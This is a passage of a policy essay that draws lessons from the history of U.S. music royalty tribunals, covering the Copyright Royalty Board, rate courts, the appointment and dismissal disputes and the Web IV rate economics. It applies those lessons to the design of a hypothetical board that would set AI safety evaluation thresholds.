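# What music royalty tribunals can teach the bodies that set technical standards for advanced AI

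## What are music royalty tribunals, and why compare them with AI standards boards?

A music royalty tribunal is a public body that sets what users of music must pay its owners when the two sides cannot agree, or when the law does not leave the price to them. The main one in the United States is the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges inside the Library of Congress. It decides, for example, how much a streaming service owes songwriters for the songs its subscribers play. Canada's Copyright Board does similar work, as do federal judges in New York for two large societies of songwriters.

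A standards board for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would instead decide which result on a safety test requires a developer to act, such as by adding stronger safeguards before releasing a model. The subjects differ, but the jobs are similar. In both, a few officials must put a figure on something that experts dispute, the parties with money at stake supply much of the evidence, and the industry may have changed by the time the figure takes effect. Royalty tribunals have faced these difficulties for decades, and their successes and failures are on the public record.

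### Two copyrights in one song

Every recorded song has two copyrights. One protects the musical work, meaning the notes and any lyrics, and the other protects the sound recording, meaning a particular performance. A singer who records another person's song creates a new sound recording but gains no claim on the musical work. The rights begin with songwriters and performers, but *The Seesaw Effect* (Lichtman, 2024) describes how they become divided. Songwriters commonly work through music publishers and performers through record labels, and because owners can split and transfer a copyright, dozens of companies may each control a piece of one song.

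Each copyright divides again by type of use. The right to copy and distribute a musical work is called the mechanical right, a term that the Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2021) traces to the piano rolls and records of 1909. A separate right covers performing the work in public, which includes radio play and streaming as well as concerts. Lichtman counts five permissions behind a single on-demand stream: to copy the recording, to perform it, to copy the musical work, to distribute it and to perform it. Lichtman also notes that a federal appeals court listed six in 2020. Radio-like services, where software picks songs in a style the listener chooses, need three permissions.

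Congress limited the performance right in sound recordings to digital transmission, so ordinary AM and FM stations need no permission to broadcast a recording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid* explains that an American radio station must pay the songwriter but not the singer.

### Why nobody bargains song by song

Spotify offers more than 100 million songs. A service that had to find and bargain with every owner of every song would never open. Owners had the same problem with users a century ago, when restaurants and dance halls across the country played their music without permission. In 1914 the composer Victor Herbert and a few colleagues founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), the first American collecting society. In a 1979 case that the television network CBS had brought against ASCAP and its rival BMI,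 the U.S. Supreme Court explained that they founded it because there were so many users, and most performances were so brief, that individual owners could not negotiate with users or detect those who didn't pay.

ASCAP sold a blanket licence. For one fee, usually a flat sum or a share of revenue, the licensee may perform every work in the society's repertory as often as it likes for a set term. This suits users who cannot plan ahead, such as concert promoters, who typically do not know which songs an artist will perform.

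But a society that licenses millions of works together faces far less competition than an owner who licenses alone. In 1941 the US Department of Justice sued both ASCAP and BMI, which broadcasters had founded two years earlier to escape ASCAP's rising prices. Anu Sawkar, a Federal Trade Commission lawyer, recounted this history at Columbia Law School's *Kernochan Symposium 2024* (2024). The government argued that the societies were fixing prices, and it settled both cases with consent decrees, which are agreements that a court enforces. Amended versions still bind both societies. Each must license anyone who applies, leave its members free to license their songs directly, and accept a judge's decision on a reasonable fee if bargaining fails. The applicant may use the music in the meantime.

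Congress had already gone further with the mechanical right. A statutory licence, which the legislature creates, lets anyone use a work without the owner's consent if they pay the official rate and keep to the terms. In *Past and Present Copyright Tribunals for Setting Royalties in the United States* (2025), Ruwe, who sits on the Copyright Royalty Board, dates the first one to 1909, at two cents a use. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Dolly Parton, who owns the musical works she wrote, though other singers can record and sell their own versions without her permission.

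In 2027, a record company will owe 13.6 cents for each song on each disc or download it sells, or 2.62 cents per minute of playing time if that comes to more, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). A six-minute song will therefore cost 15.7 cents a copy. No such licence exists for using a song in a film or an advertisement, so the owner can refuse.

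### Who does what today

In the United States, the tasks divide according to how the listener hears the song.

| Use | Musical work | Sound recording |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand streaming (Spotify, Apple Music) | Mechanical right: statutory licence at the Copyright Royalty Board's rate. Performance right: collecting societies, with a rate court for ASCAP and BMI | Private deal with the record label |
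| Radio-style streaming (Pandora's original service) | Collecting societies, with a rate court for ASCAP and BMI | Statutory licence at the Board's rate |
| AM/FM radio | Collecting societies, with a rate court for ASCAP and BMI | No payment due |
| CD or vinyl record | Statutory licence at the Board's rate, or a private deal | Private deal, or the label's own recording |
| Concert | Collecting societies, with a rate court for ASCAP and BMI | No recording in use |

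The Copyright Royalty Board is the third American body to set copyright royalty rates since 1978. The Librarian of Congress appoints its judges for staggered six-year terms. According to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Recent Announcements* (2026), one judge must know copyright law well, another must know economics, and a third must have at least five years' experience judging cases. The Board usually sets rates for five years at a time. In each case, the parties first negotiate voluntarily for three months, and the judges may adopt a settlement as the rate for everyone, including users who took no part in it. If talks fail, the parties file written testimony, the judges hold a hearing, and the loser can appeal to a federal court in Washington.

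The case on mechanical royalties for 2028 to 2032 shows both routes at once. In July the Copyright Royalty Board (2026) published for comment a proposed settlement that covers discs and downloads. No settlement yet covers the streaming rates, and in October Amazon, Apple, Google, Pandora and Spotify filed the rates they want (Music Business Worldwide, *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want*, 2026).

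When ASCAP or BMI cannot agree on a fee with a user, either side can go to the rate court. This court has no permanent bench, and the federal court for the Southern District of New York assigns a judge at random. A trial judge estimated that ASCAP and BMI hold about 46.5 and 45.4 per cent of the market, according to the Second Circuit's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (2026). Two smaller societies, SESAC and Global Music Rights, share the remaining eight per cent and do not operate under a decree.

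Two non-profit collectives collect and distribute royalties under the Board's licences, but neither sets the rate. SoundExchange collects from radio-style services for the use of recordings. It pays half to the copyright owner, usually a label, 45 per cent to the featured artist, and five per cent to a fund for session musicians and backing singers. The Mechanical Licensing Collective collects from streaming and download services for the use of musical works. Since it opened in 2021, it has enrolled nearly 90,000 members and paid out nearly $4 billion, according to Hollabaugh (2026) in *U.S. Register Of Copyrights Continues Designation Of The MLC*. The services that pay the royalties also pay its running costs. The Board can fix the amount, and a separate body represents the services when it is disputed. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) renewed the mandates of that body and the Mechanical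 Licensing Collective in June after a public review.

Other countries handle music licensing differently. The Copyright Board of Canada approves tariffs for both musical works and sound recordings, for users ranging from satellite radio to hotels. It also settles individual disputes on request and grants licences when nobody can find the owner. According to the Board's *Mandate, Jurisdiction & Role*, its governing statute requires rates that are "fair and equitable" and proceedings as quick as fairness permits. The Nordic countries have relied since the 1950s on extended collective licensing, in which a society's agreement with a user also binds owners who never joined the society, unless they opt out.

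### What an AI standards board would decide

A board for advanced AI would have to make at least four choices. It would choose a test, because a danger such as skill at cyber-attack has no natural unit of measurement. It would set the score on that test that triggers a duty, known in AI policy as an evaluation threshold. It would specify the safeguard that the developer must add. And it would decide who checks, which could be the developer's own staff, a government laboratory, or an independent verification organisation (a private body that a government designates for the purpose). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considers thresholds necessary for fitting rules to the right targets, but concedes that they are imperfect and easy to criticise.

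One body need not make all of these choices. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball for a government commission to license private organisations with technical and legal credibility and proven independence from industry. Each organisation would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that opt in, and audit them once a year. The organisations would choose the test and the score as well as do the checking. A legislature could instead give the first three choices to a public board and leave only the last to private organisations.

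Suppose a public board's only task is to set the score on a simulated network-attack test above which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. In the test, the model starts with access to one machine in a mock company network and must reach a protected database. Evaluators run the test ten times and count the successes. The board proposes a threshold of two. If a model succeeds more than twice, its developer must add safeguards before release, such as identity checks on customers and filters that block requests for help with an attack.

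Developers will object that the threshold of two successes is too low, because the mock network has no defenders watching it and identity checks drive away the security professionals who would use the model to find and repair weaknesses. Hospitals and banks will answer that a criminal can run an attack a thousand times, so even one success in ten is enough to do harm. Statisticians will object that the sample is too small. A model that succeeds on average in a fifth of its attempts would still exceed the threshold in about one round of testing in three, and one that succeeds in two-fifths would fail to exceed it in about one round in six. More runs would reduce both errors but cost more.

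### What others have taken from royalty boards

Writers on AI often look to music royalties for ways to pay for the songs, books and pictures that developers copy to train their models, rather than for lessons about setting standards. *Computational Copyright* (2023) bases a royalty scheme for music-generating AI on how Spotify and YouTube share revenue. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) includes a royalty pool in its economic model. Ruwe offered his history of the American tribunals partly as background for people designing licences for AI.

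The U.S. Copyright Office agreed with critics in *Generative AI Training* (2025) that a compulsory licence for training would have "significant disadvantages", including that fixed rates and terms "can set practices in stone". Much the same worry applies to AI safety, since a threshold in a regulation can also outlast the conditions that made it sensible.

This literature hardly addresses safety. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) sorts the proposals it reviews into disclosure duties, support for licensing markets, and technical standards for reserving rights. Those standards cover machine-readable notices that let an owner forbid copying, and have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) did look for lessons for AI standards, and attributed the difficulty to missing definitions and rapid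 growth in uses. No published work appears to apply the record of royalty tribunals to AI safety standards. Any lesson for the network-attack board is therefore a new inference from the music record, and none of the judges and scholars who describe that record has endorsed it.

### Four problems in common

A rule-making body is captured when its membership, money, information or procedure bends it towards the interests of those it governs. Royalty cases attract the people who will pay or receive the royalties. In the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Digital Performance*, which covers internet radio for 2026 to 2030, one joint petition came from SoundExchange, all three major record labels, two performers' unions, a trade association of independent labels and an independent music company. These organisations know the market, and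 a tribunal needs their evidence. The network-attack board would likewise depend on developers for access to unreleased models and probably for many of the people who understand how to test them.

Measurement would be difficult even for disinterested experts. In the concert case that the Second Circuit decided in February 2026, BMI wanted 0.8 per cent of a broad measure of promoters' revenue, and the promoters offered between 0.21 and 0.275 per cent of ticket sales. BMI's economist supported its figure with sixteen real licences from similar markets, adjusting each for differences in repertory and revenue. After a five-week trial, the judge set the rate at 0.5 per cent. The appeals court overturned that rate, partly because the judge had relied too heavily on the less comparable licences. Both sides accepted that the licences were real but disagreed about which ones resembled the case at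 hand. The network-attack board would face the same kind of question when asked how closely its mock network resembled a hospital's.

Technical change can make a rule fail even if it was sound when written. Congress wrote much of American music law for discs and radio, and on-demand streaming has features of both, which is why one stream now requires so many permissions. A threshold for a single model working alone could fail in a similar way once developers run hundreds of copies of a model as a team, because no single copy would exceed it.

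Royalty decisions can also come late. The Copyright Royalty Board had scheduled supplemental closing arguments on internet radio rates for 13 February 2026, after the rate period began on 1 January. The concert case concerned fees going back to 2014. The appeals court sent them back to the trial judge, and BMI (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court. These delays do limited damage in music because users can pay an interim rate and make up the difference later, as the concert promoters agreed to do. The network-attack board would have no similar remedy if a developer had already released its model.

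## Why did the United States replace its royalty tribunal twice?

For most of the twentieth century, the United States had a statutory licence for music but no tribunal to set its price. Ruwe notes that the mechanical royalty stayed at its 1909 level of two cents until 1976, when Congress raised it to 2.75 cents. Consumer prices had risen roughly sixfold by then. An industry witness suggested periodic adjustments at a 1967 hearing. In 1975 Barbara Ringer, then Register of Copyrights (the head of the U.S. Copyright Office), told Congress that a separate tribunal could make these adjustments under standards that Congress set. Congress created such a tribunal in 1976 and has replaced it twice since.

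| | Copyright Royalty Tribunal (1978–1993) | Arbitration panels (1993–2004) | Copyright Royalty Board (since 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Five commissioners, then three from 1990 | Three arbitrators, new for each case | Three judges |
| Who chose them | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Librarian of Congress chose two, who chose the third | The Librarian of Congress |
| Term | Seven years | One case | Six years, staggered |
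| Who paid them | The government | The parties, in rate cases | The government |
| Time allowed for a rate case | One year | 180 days, then up to 120 for the Librarian's review | Eleven months after the last settlement talks |

### The Copyright Royalty Tribunal

The Tribunal looked like a small version of the big federal regulatory commissions, but the 1976 statute did not require its members to have any knowledge of copyright, economics or the music trade. In 1980, in its first large music case, it raised the mechanical royalty to four cents, starting in July 1981. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the new rate.

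The same court stopped the Tribunal from reconsidering the rate every year. Congress had authorised reviews only in 1980, in 1987 and every tenth year after that, so the commissioners could schedule increases in advance but could not reopen the rate between reviews. In 1987 the publishers, songwriters and record companies reached a settlement, so the Tribunal had no contested case to hear. There were long gaps in its work on music, but the commissioners were paid throughout.

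Congress cut the number of commissioners from five to three in 1990, after concluding that three could handle the work. Two years later it gave the Tribunal the job of distributing a new royalty on digital audio recorders. Ruwe reports that critics still thought the Tribunal had too little to do. Congress abolished it in 1993.

The complaint about waste does not show that the commissioners set bad rates. Congress also caused much of the idleness by hiring full-time officials and then letting them revisit the main music rate only once a decade. The timing turned out badly too, because the standing body was gone by the time Congress created new statutory licences for digital performances of sound recordings, including internet radio, in 1995 and 1998. Those licences produced some of the hardest rate cases that any American royalty tribunal has heard.

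### The arbitration panels

Under the 1993 law the government assembled a panel only when a case needed one. The Librarian of Congress picked two arbitrators from lists that arbitration associations supplied, and those two picked a third to preside. The panel heard the evidence and had up to 180 days to recommend a rate.

The Librarian then had 90 days to accept or reject the recommendation, with the Register's advice. He could reject it only if the panel had acted arbitrarily or contrary to the Copyright Act. If he rejected it, he had another 30 days to set a rate himself, using only the record the panel had compiled. He could not call new witnesses or send the case back for more hearings.

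The arrangement ended the problem of idle officials, but it was expensive. Arbitrators charged between $200 and $400 an hour, according to Ruwe. When a panel divided royalties already collected, its fees came out of those royalties. In rate cases, the parties paid. Three arbitrators working 500 hours each at $300 an hour would have cost them $450,000, on top of their own lawyers and economists. A student radio station, unlike the record industry, could not afford its share of such a bill, and if it stayed out of the case it would still owe the rate that was set.

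Critics also complained that parties could not predict who would hear their case, and that the panels had no institutional expertise. Arbitrators who had spent six months learning how internet radio worked took that knowledge with them when they finished. The next panel had to learn the subject again, and its members did not have to see the issues the same way.

#### The webcasting case of 2002

The first case on internet radio, or webcasting, showed all these weaknesses. The statutory licence took effect in October 1998. Congress had told the arbitrators to find the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed in a market. In February 2002 a panel recommended that internet-only stations pay 0.14 cents each time one listener heard one recording, and that AM and FM stations streaming their broadcasts pay 0.07 cents.

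In May the Librarian, James Billington, rejected the recommendation on the advice of Marybeth Peters, the Register. In June he set a single rate of 0.07 cents for both kinds of station. For an internet-only station that averaged 1,000 listeners and played fifteen songs an hour around the clock, the change cut the yearly bill from about $184,000 to about $92,000.

The officials and the arbitrators had both relied mainly on the same real licence as evidence of the right rate. The licence, which Yahoo had signed with the record industry, charged far more for songs on internet-only stations than for songs in rebroadcast radio programmes. The panel decided that the two sides had set the first price too high and the second too low for reasons of their own. It narrowed the gap but kept the internet-only rate at twice the other. Peters concluded that this explanation left the panel with no evidence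 for charging the two kinds of station different rates.

That is a reasonable criticism, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the Librarian's decision in 2005. But the procedure was strange, because the parties had paid for months of hearings before three arbitrators, and an official who had heard none of the witnesses then halved the most contested rate within a month. Many small webcasters said that even at the lower rate, the royalties would exceed their entire revenue. In December 2002 Congress passed a law that let them negotiate with the body that collected the royalties to pay a share of their revenue instead. By then, webcasters had been running up debts for four years without knowing how much they owed.

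### The Copyright Royalty Board

In 2004 Congress returned to a standing body but tried to avoid the faults of the old one. It required expertise, as the previous section described, and according to Ruwe, every judge must also have at least seven years of legal experience. The judges' terms are staggered by two years, so that a single Librarian is less likely to fill all three seats at once and at least two judges should normally remember the last case. The government pays the judges' salaries. A party pays a $150 filing fee to take part, though its own lawyers and experts cost far more.

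The new law also narrowed the power Billington had used. The Register still answers new questions of law that come up during a case and reviews the judges' decisions, but only for legal error. Neither the Register nor the Librarian can substitute a different rate.

Complaints have continued, mostly about consistency and delay, and Congress responded in 2019 by lifting a cap on the Board's staff. Some cases still take years. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit threw out the judges' division of cable television royalties from 2014 to 2017, as Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reported. Constitutional challenges posed a more serious threat to the Board.

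#### Intercollegiate Broadcasting and the power to dismiss

Under the US Constitution, the President nominates senior federal officials, called principal officers, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, who answer to someone above them. The Librarian of Congress appoints the royalty judges, so the arrangement was lawful only if they were inferior officers. In 2009 Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, warned that they might be principal officers, given how much money and how many businesses depended on their decisions.

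Intercollegiate Broadcasting System, an association of school and college stations, challenged the judges' appointment in a case about a minimum fee of $500 a year for each station or channel. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit held that the judges had so much power and so much protection from dismissal that they were principal officers, whom the President should have appointed. The Librarian approved their procedural rules and the Register could correct their legal errors, but no superior could change a rate. The Librarian could dismiss a judge only for misconduct, neglect of duty or a similar cause.

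The court struck out the limits on dismissing the judges, a smaller remedy than leaving the Board without judges until Congress acted. It reasoned that judges whom the Librarian could dismiss at any time had a superior and were therefore inferior officers, so the Librarian could lawfully appoint them.

The $500 fee was thrown out because the judges' appointments were invalid when they set it. A newly appointed panel reviewed the same record afresh and again set the fee at $500. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in August 2015, with less than five months left in the five-year period the fee governed.

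The case therefore changed nothing for the stations, but since 2012 it has allowed the Librarian to dismiss the judges without giving a reason, even though the statute still promises them "full independence" in setting rates. A dismissed judge's successor would still have to justify any rate on the written record and defend it on appeal, so a threat of dismissal could not easily produce a rate with no evidence behind it. It could, however, influence which rate the judges choose within the range the evidence allows, which in royalty cases is often wide.

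In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found a similar defect in the appointment of judges who review patents, but chose a different remedy. A lower court had made those judges easier to dismiss, as the D.C. Circuit had done with the royalty judges in 2012. The Supreme Court instead left the judges' protection from dismissal in place and gave the director of the Patent Office power to review their decisions.

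### The fight over the Library of Congress

Since 2012 the judges' job security has depended on the Librarian, and who holds that office has been in dispute since May 2025. On 8 May President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden. Two days later he dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register, and the administration then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter's office had published a draft of its report on AI training the day before her dismissal. Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, said the timing was no coincidence, but the administration's legal case rests on the President's general power over officials who carry out the law.

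Perlmutter sued. She argues that only the Librarian can dismiss the Register, and that the statute letting a President fill vacancies temporarily covers executive agencies but not the Library of Congress. The government replies that the Library exercises executive power when it administers copyright. It can cite the 2012 ruling, in which the D.C. Circuit had to treat the Library as an executive department to find that the Librarian could appoint the royalty judges.

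In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit ordered that Perlmutter could stay in office while the case continued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place (Law360, *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*). The Court did so just after its rulings on the removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission and Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve (Mount 2026, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*). The underlying question is still undecided, and the administration has gone back to the D.C. Circuit to argue that the decision protecting Cook for now does not help Perlmutter (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

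Neither Perlmutter nor Hayden was a royalty judge, but the outcome matters to the judges. If the President can install an acting Librarian, that person can dismiss all three of them. Had Blanche's appointment taken full effect, the official with that power would also have been a leader of the Justice Department, which enforces the antitrust decrees against ASCAP and BMI. The outcome also matters for rates already set, because the Intercollegiate case showed that a court can throw out a rate over a defect in someone's appointment, and a party unhappy with a recent rate can now look for a new defect.

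#### H.R. 6028

Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act (H.R. 6028) in November 2025. A committee approved it 11 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 8 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2025). The text in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026) would split the offices of Librarian and Register. Leaders of Congress would choose the Librarian, whom they could dismiss at any time by majority vote. The President would appoint the Register to a ten-year term with the Senate's consent, after considering three names from senior members of four committees.

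The royalty judges would move under the Register, who would appoint new judges and take over the Librarian's power to discipline and dismiss judges, including those already in office. A judge appointed by an acting Register would be an acting judge, whom a Senate-confirmed Register could remove at any time. The bill would also ratify everything the Copyright Office and the judges have done since 8 May 2025, the day Hayden was dismissed. This would block most challenges of the kind that undid the $500 fee.

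So the bill would make it much clearer who the judges answer to, but it would not restore the protection they lost in 2012. At present one official reviews the judges' legal reasoning and another can dismiss them. Under H.R. 6028 the Register would do both, and the bill does not limit the President's power to dismiss the Register. The Register's ten-year term would be longer than two presidential terms, but it would protect the Register only if Presidents respected it.

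Even the bill's supporters in the House placed the Copyright Office in different branches of government. During the debate, Griffith spoke of it as part of the executive branch, while Morelle, who managed the bill for the Democrats, told the House that it would remain in the legislative branch. The distinction could matter in court because the government's argument against Perlmutter depends on which branch the office belongs to.

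Supporters of the bill stressed accountability and stability. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that a presidential appointment would make an influential office much more political. Music Business Worldwide's *A bill moving through Congress* reported that a coalition of library, technology and public-interest groups asked for full hearings before Congress separated the Copyright Office from the Library. Both objections concern copyright policy in general and hardly touch on the royalty judges. Reid's *The Copyright Office Leadership Fracas and the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* had linked the original version of the bill to pressure to resolve the constitutional problem that Perlmutter's case exposed.

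The Senate has not acted on H.R. 6028 since receiving it on 9 June. The House passed a second bill with the same title, H.R. 10204, by voice vote on 14 September, and it reached the Senate the next day. FastDemocracy's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026) lists no further action on it.

### The same choices for the network-attack board

A legislature that created the network-attack board would also have to decide whether the board's members are permanent, who pays for them and who can dismiss them.

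The case for standing members is stronger here than it was for the Tribunal, provided the statute lets them reopen the threshold whenever they have reason to. New models appear every few months, and each raises the question of whether two successes in ten is still the right threshold, so the members would not sit idle for years. If ad hoc panels made the decision, one might set the threshold at two and another, a year later and with the same evidence, might set it at four. A developer planning its safeguards could not know which to prepare for. But people who understand how to attack a network are scarce and their knowledge dates quickly, so a member with a six-year term might be out of touch by the third year. A small permanent board could hire outside testers for each review, while still making the decision itself and remembering why it made the last one.

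Funding is easier to judge. If the board copied the arbitration panels and split an hourly bill among the participants, developers would easily afford their share, but hospitals and banks that want a stricter threshold might stay away. The board would then hear mostly from the companies it was meant to restrain. Taxpayers could fund the board instead, as they fund the royalty judges, or developers could pay a levy that each owed whether or not it took part and whatever the board decided. Streaming services already pay the running costs of the Mechanical Licensing Collective on roughly that basis, and the Copyright Royalty Board sets the charge if the parties cannot agree on it.

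The hardest choice is how much to protect the board's members from dismissal. Suppose the board plans to lower the threshold from two successes to one, and a developer with a model due for release complains to the White House. Members who can be dismissed at any time have a reason to delay the change, even if nobody threatens them. But Congress cannot simply forbid dismissal. On the reasoning of the 2012 ruling, members who are protected from dismissal and whose decisions are final would need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. Other countries have more freedom to protect members. Members of Canada's Copyright Board, for example, serve fixed terms of up to five years, and the government can remove them only for cause.

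*Arthrex* suggests a compromise for the United States, in which members keep their posts for a fixed term but a senior official can review the threshold they set. The webcasting case suggests that this power needs limits. An official who has seen none of the test runs should not be able to replace a threshold of two with a threshold of four in thirty days. A better rule would have the official return the decision to the board with published reasons and let the board run more tests before answering. It is unclear whether this weaker form of review would satisfy the courts.

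Somebody would probably challenge whatever the legislature chose, and the challenge might succeed years later on grounds unrelated to cyber-attacks. When the D.C. Circuit threw out the $500 fee, the stations lost little, since the amount was small and the judges could set it again for a period that had mostly passed. If a court threw out the network-attack threshold, developers could release models with no threshold in force. The statute should therefore specify which threshold applies in the meantime, and the obvious candidate is the last one that a lawful board adopted.

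## How did tribunals put a number on something the experts disputed?

Members of a royalty tribunal need to be told what to look for, whoever appoints them. From 1998 to 2018, Congress gave American tribunals two different instructions, depending on how the user played or copied the music.

Section 801(b) of the Copyright Act set four goals for mechanical royalty rates. The rate should make creative works as widely available to the public as possible. It should give the copyright owner a fair return and the user a fair income. It should reflect what each side contributed in creativity, technology, investment and risk, and it should disrupt the industries involved as little as possible. Congress did not rank the goals or explain how to weigh them against each other.

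Congress wanted internet radio royalties to reflect market prices, so it set a "willing buyer, willing seller" standard, which the webcasting arbitrators applied in 2002. The tribunal had to consider whether a service encourages people to buy music or gives them a reason not to, and it could look at real licences from similar markets. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 extended this standard to mechanical royalties.

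### Should a tribunal copy the market?

*Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses* (Victor, 2020) criticizes the change at length. Most scholars explain statutory licences as a way to avoid the cost of bargaining with thousands of owners. If that were their only purpose, a tribunal should set the rate a market would have set, because the cost of bargaining was the market's only fault. Victor thinks the licences were also meant to help new technologies become established. The 1909 licence let player pianos and phonographs spread while composers still got paid. Tribunals that later applied the four goals often chose rates from the lower end of the range that comparison deals suggested, which helped new services such as digital radio get started.

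On this view, a tribunal that copies the market price restores the barrier the licence was meant to lower. Victor also considers the market standard subjective and easy to manipulate. He discloses that he represented a party in the last mechanical case under the old goals.

Songwriters and publishers had long wanted the change because they believed the four goals held their royalties down (Abowd, 2021, *Something Old, Something New*). They had a fair point about who pays for public access. Songwriters cannot refuse to sell, so if a tribunal sets the price below the market's, they subsidise streaming services that still pay their landlords and engineers in full. Judges can also test the evidence from comparison deals, because lawyers can cross-examine the people who signed them, whereas nobody has a similar measure of what public access is worth.

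Abowd, who works for a music publisher, expects the market standard to favour songwriters somewhat. But he finds cases under the two standards more alike than different, and thinks the effect may be smaller than owners hope or services fear.

The judges first have to decide which market to look at and how much competition it ought to have, although both sides tend to talk as if the market already had a price to copy. Those two decisions settled most of Web IV, the case in which the Copyright Royalty Board set the price of recordings on radio-style internet services for 2016 to 2020.

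### Five cents or twenty-five

The table gives the main Web IV proposals for 2016 and the result in cents per hundred plays, where one play means one listener hearing one recording. The figures come from the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Webcasting* and a later article by one of its judges.

| | Free services with advertisements | Subscription services | Main evidence |
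|---|---|---|---|
| iHeart | 5 | 5 | Extra plays under its licence from Warner |
| Pandora | 11 to 12 | 21.5 to 22.4 | Its licence from independent labels |
| SoundExchange | 25 | 25 | Licences held by on-demand services |
| The judges | 17 | 22 | All three, with corrections |

iHeart owns about 850 American radio stations and streams their programmes. SoundExchange appeared for the record labels and performers. In 2015 Pandora was paying 14 cents on its free service and 25 on its subscription service under an earlier settlement, while services outside any settlement owed the Board's rate of 23 cents.

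The gap between iHeart's figure and SoundExchange's came to $200 million for every hundred billion plays. American radio-style services make hundreds of billions of plays a year, according to the D.C. Circuit's *National Religious Broadcasters Noncommercial Music License Committee v. CRB* (2023).

George Johnson, a songwriter who publishes his own music, asked for far more. He proposed at least a dollar per hundred plays, and as much as $22 for subscription services, reasoning partly from the price of a Beatles album in 1964, which he put at $38 in modern money. The judges praised his account of what streaming had done to people like him but rejected his rates. He had no expert witness and no evidence that anyone would agree to them, and the market standard gave no weight to his view of what music ought to be worth.

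### The record companies' ratio

SoundExchange's main economist, Daniel Rubinfeld, and Pandora's, Carl Shapiro, had both held senior posts in the antitrust division of the US Justice Department. They disagreed about which existing market most resembled radio-style streaming.

Rubinfeld chose on-demand streaming, where services such as Spotify bargain directly with the labels. He assumed that royalties should bear the same relation to the subscription price in both kinds of service:

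A / B = C / D

- A is the average monthly price of an on-demand subscription.
- B is the royalty that on-demand services pay.
- C is the average monthly price of a radio-style subscription.
- D is the royalty that radio-style services should pay, which the judges had to find.

He put the price of an on-demand subscription at $9.86 and that of a radio-style subscription between $4.84 and $5.25. The on-demand subscription therefore cost between 1.88 and 2.04 times as much, which he rounded to twice as much, so the royalty rate for radio-style services should be half the on-demand rate. If on-demand services paid 50 cents per hundred plays, for instance, radio-style services would owe 25 cents.

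To find B, Rubinfeld examined more than 80 licences and used the 26 that guaranteed a minimum royalty per play. He added the value of lump-sum payments and advertising commitments, spread over the number of plays. He then divided by 1.1, because radio-style services owe royalties on songs that listeners skip, which on-demand services can often exclude. He also adjusted for the weaker bargaining position of independent labels. The result for 2014 was 23.76 cents per hundred plays, and yearly increases of 0.8 cents brought it to about 25 cents for 2016.

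In theory, a label wants the same royalty from a dollar of subscription money wherever the listener spends it, because it would lose money whenever a listener moved to a kind of service that paid a smaller share. A Warner executive testified that the company did aim for a similar share of revenue from all kinds of music service.

#### The survey that split the listeners

Rubinfeld checked his figure against a survey by Daniel McFadden, a Nobel laureate in economics who was also a witness for SoundExchange. McFadden asked people to choose between bundles of features, such as unlimited skips or no advertisements, and worked out from their choices how much they valued each feature. On average, they valued the features of an on-demand service 1.9 times as much as those of a radio-style service. That was close to Rubinfeld's ratio of two, and would have produced a slightly higher royalty.

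But McFadden also reported that listeners divided into those who would pay for streaming and those who were averse to paying at all. Steven Peterson, an economist for Pandora and the broadcasters' trade association, went back to the individual answers and found two separate peaks, which the average had concealed. Other evidence supported this split. Only five per cent of Pandora's listeners subscribed, and when another survey asked people whether they would pay if the free version of Pandora closed, 79 per cent said they were unlikely to.

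This undermined the ratio for free services. A free service charges no subscription, so C is zero and the formula gives a royalty of zero, which nobody wanted. SoundExchange had avoided the problem by applying the subscription result to all services. The judges accepted Rubinfeld's ratio for subscription services only. A label gives up much less when it licenses a free service to a listener who will never pay for an on-demand subscription.

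### Must-have catalogues and effective competition

The services also attacked the prices that Rubinfeld had started from. An on-demand service has to play whatever a subscriber asks for, so it needs the recordings of all three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, and cannot replace one with another. Economists call such sellers complementary oligopolists, and the lawyers in Web IV called their catalogues "must-have".

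Three sellers of this kind can charge more in total than a single monopolist would, leaving both listeners and labels worse off. Suppose a service would have 100,000 subscribers if the labels charged nothing, and loses 10,000 for each dollar that royalties add to the monthly price. A monopolist that owned all the music would charge $5, keep 50,000 subscribers and collect $250,000 a month. Three must-have labels that set their charges separately would each charge $2.50, or $7.50 in total. Only 25,000 people would subscribe, and the labels would collect a combined $187,500 a month. The total charge is higher because each label keeps all of its own price increase but bears only a third of the loss when subscribers leave.

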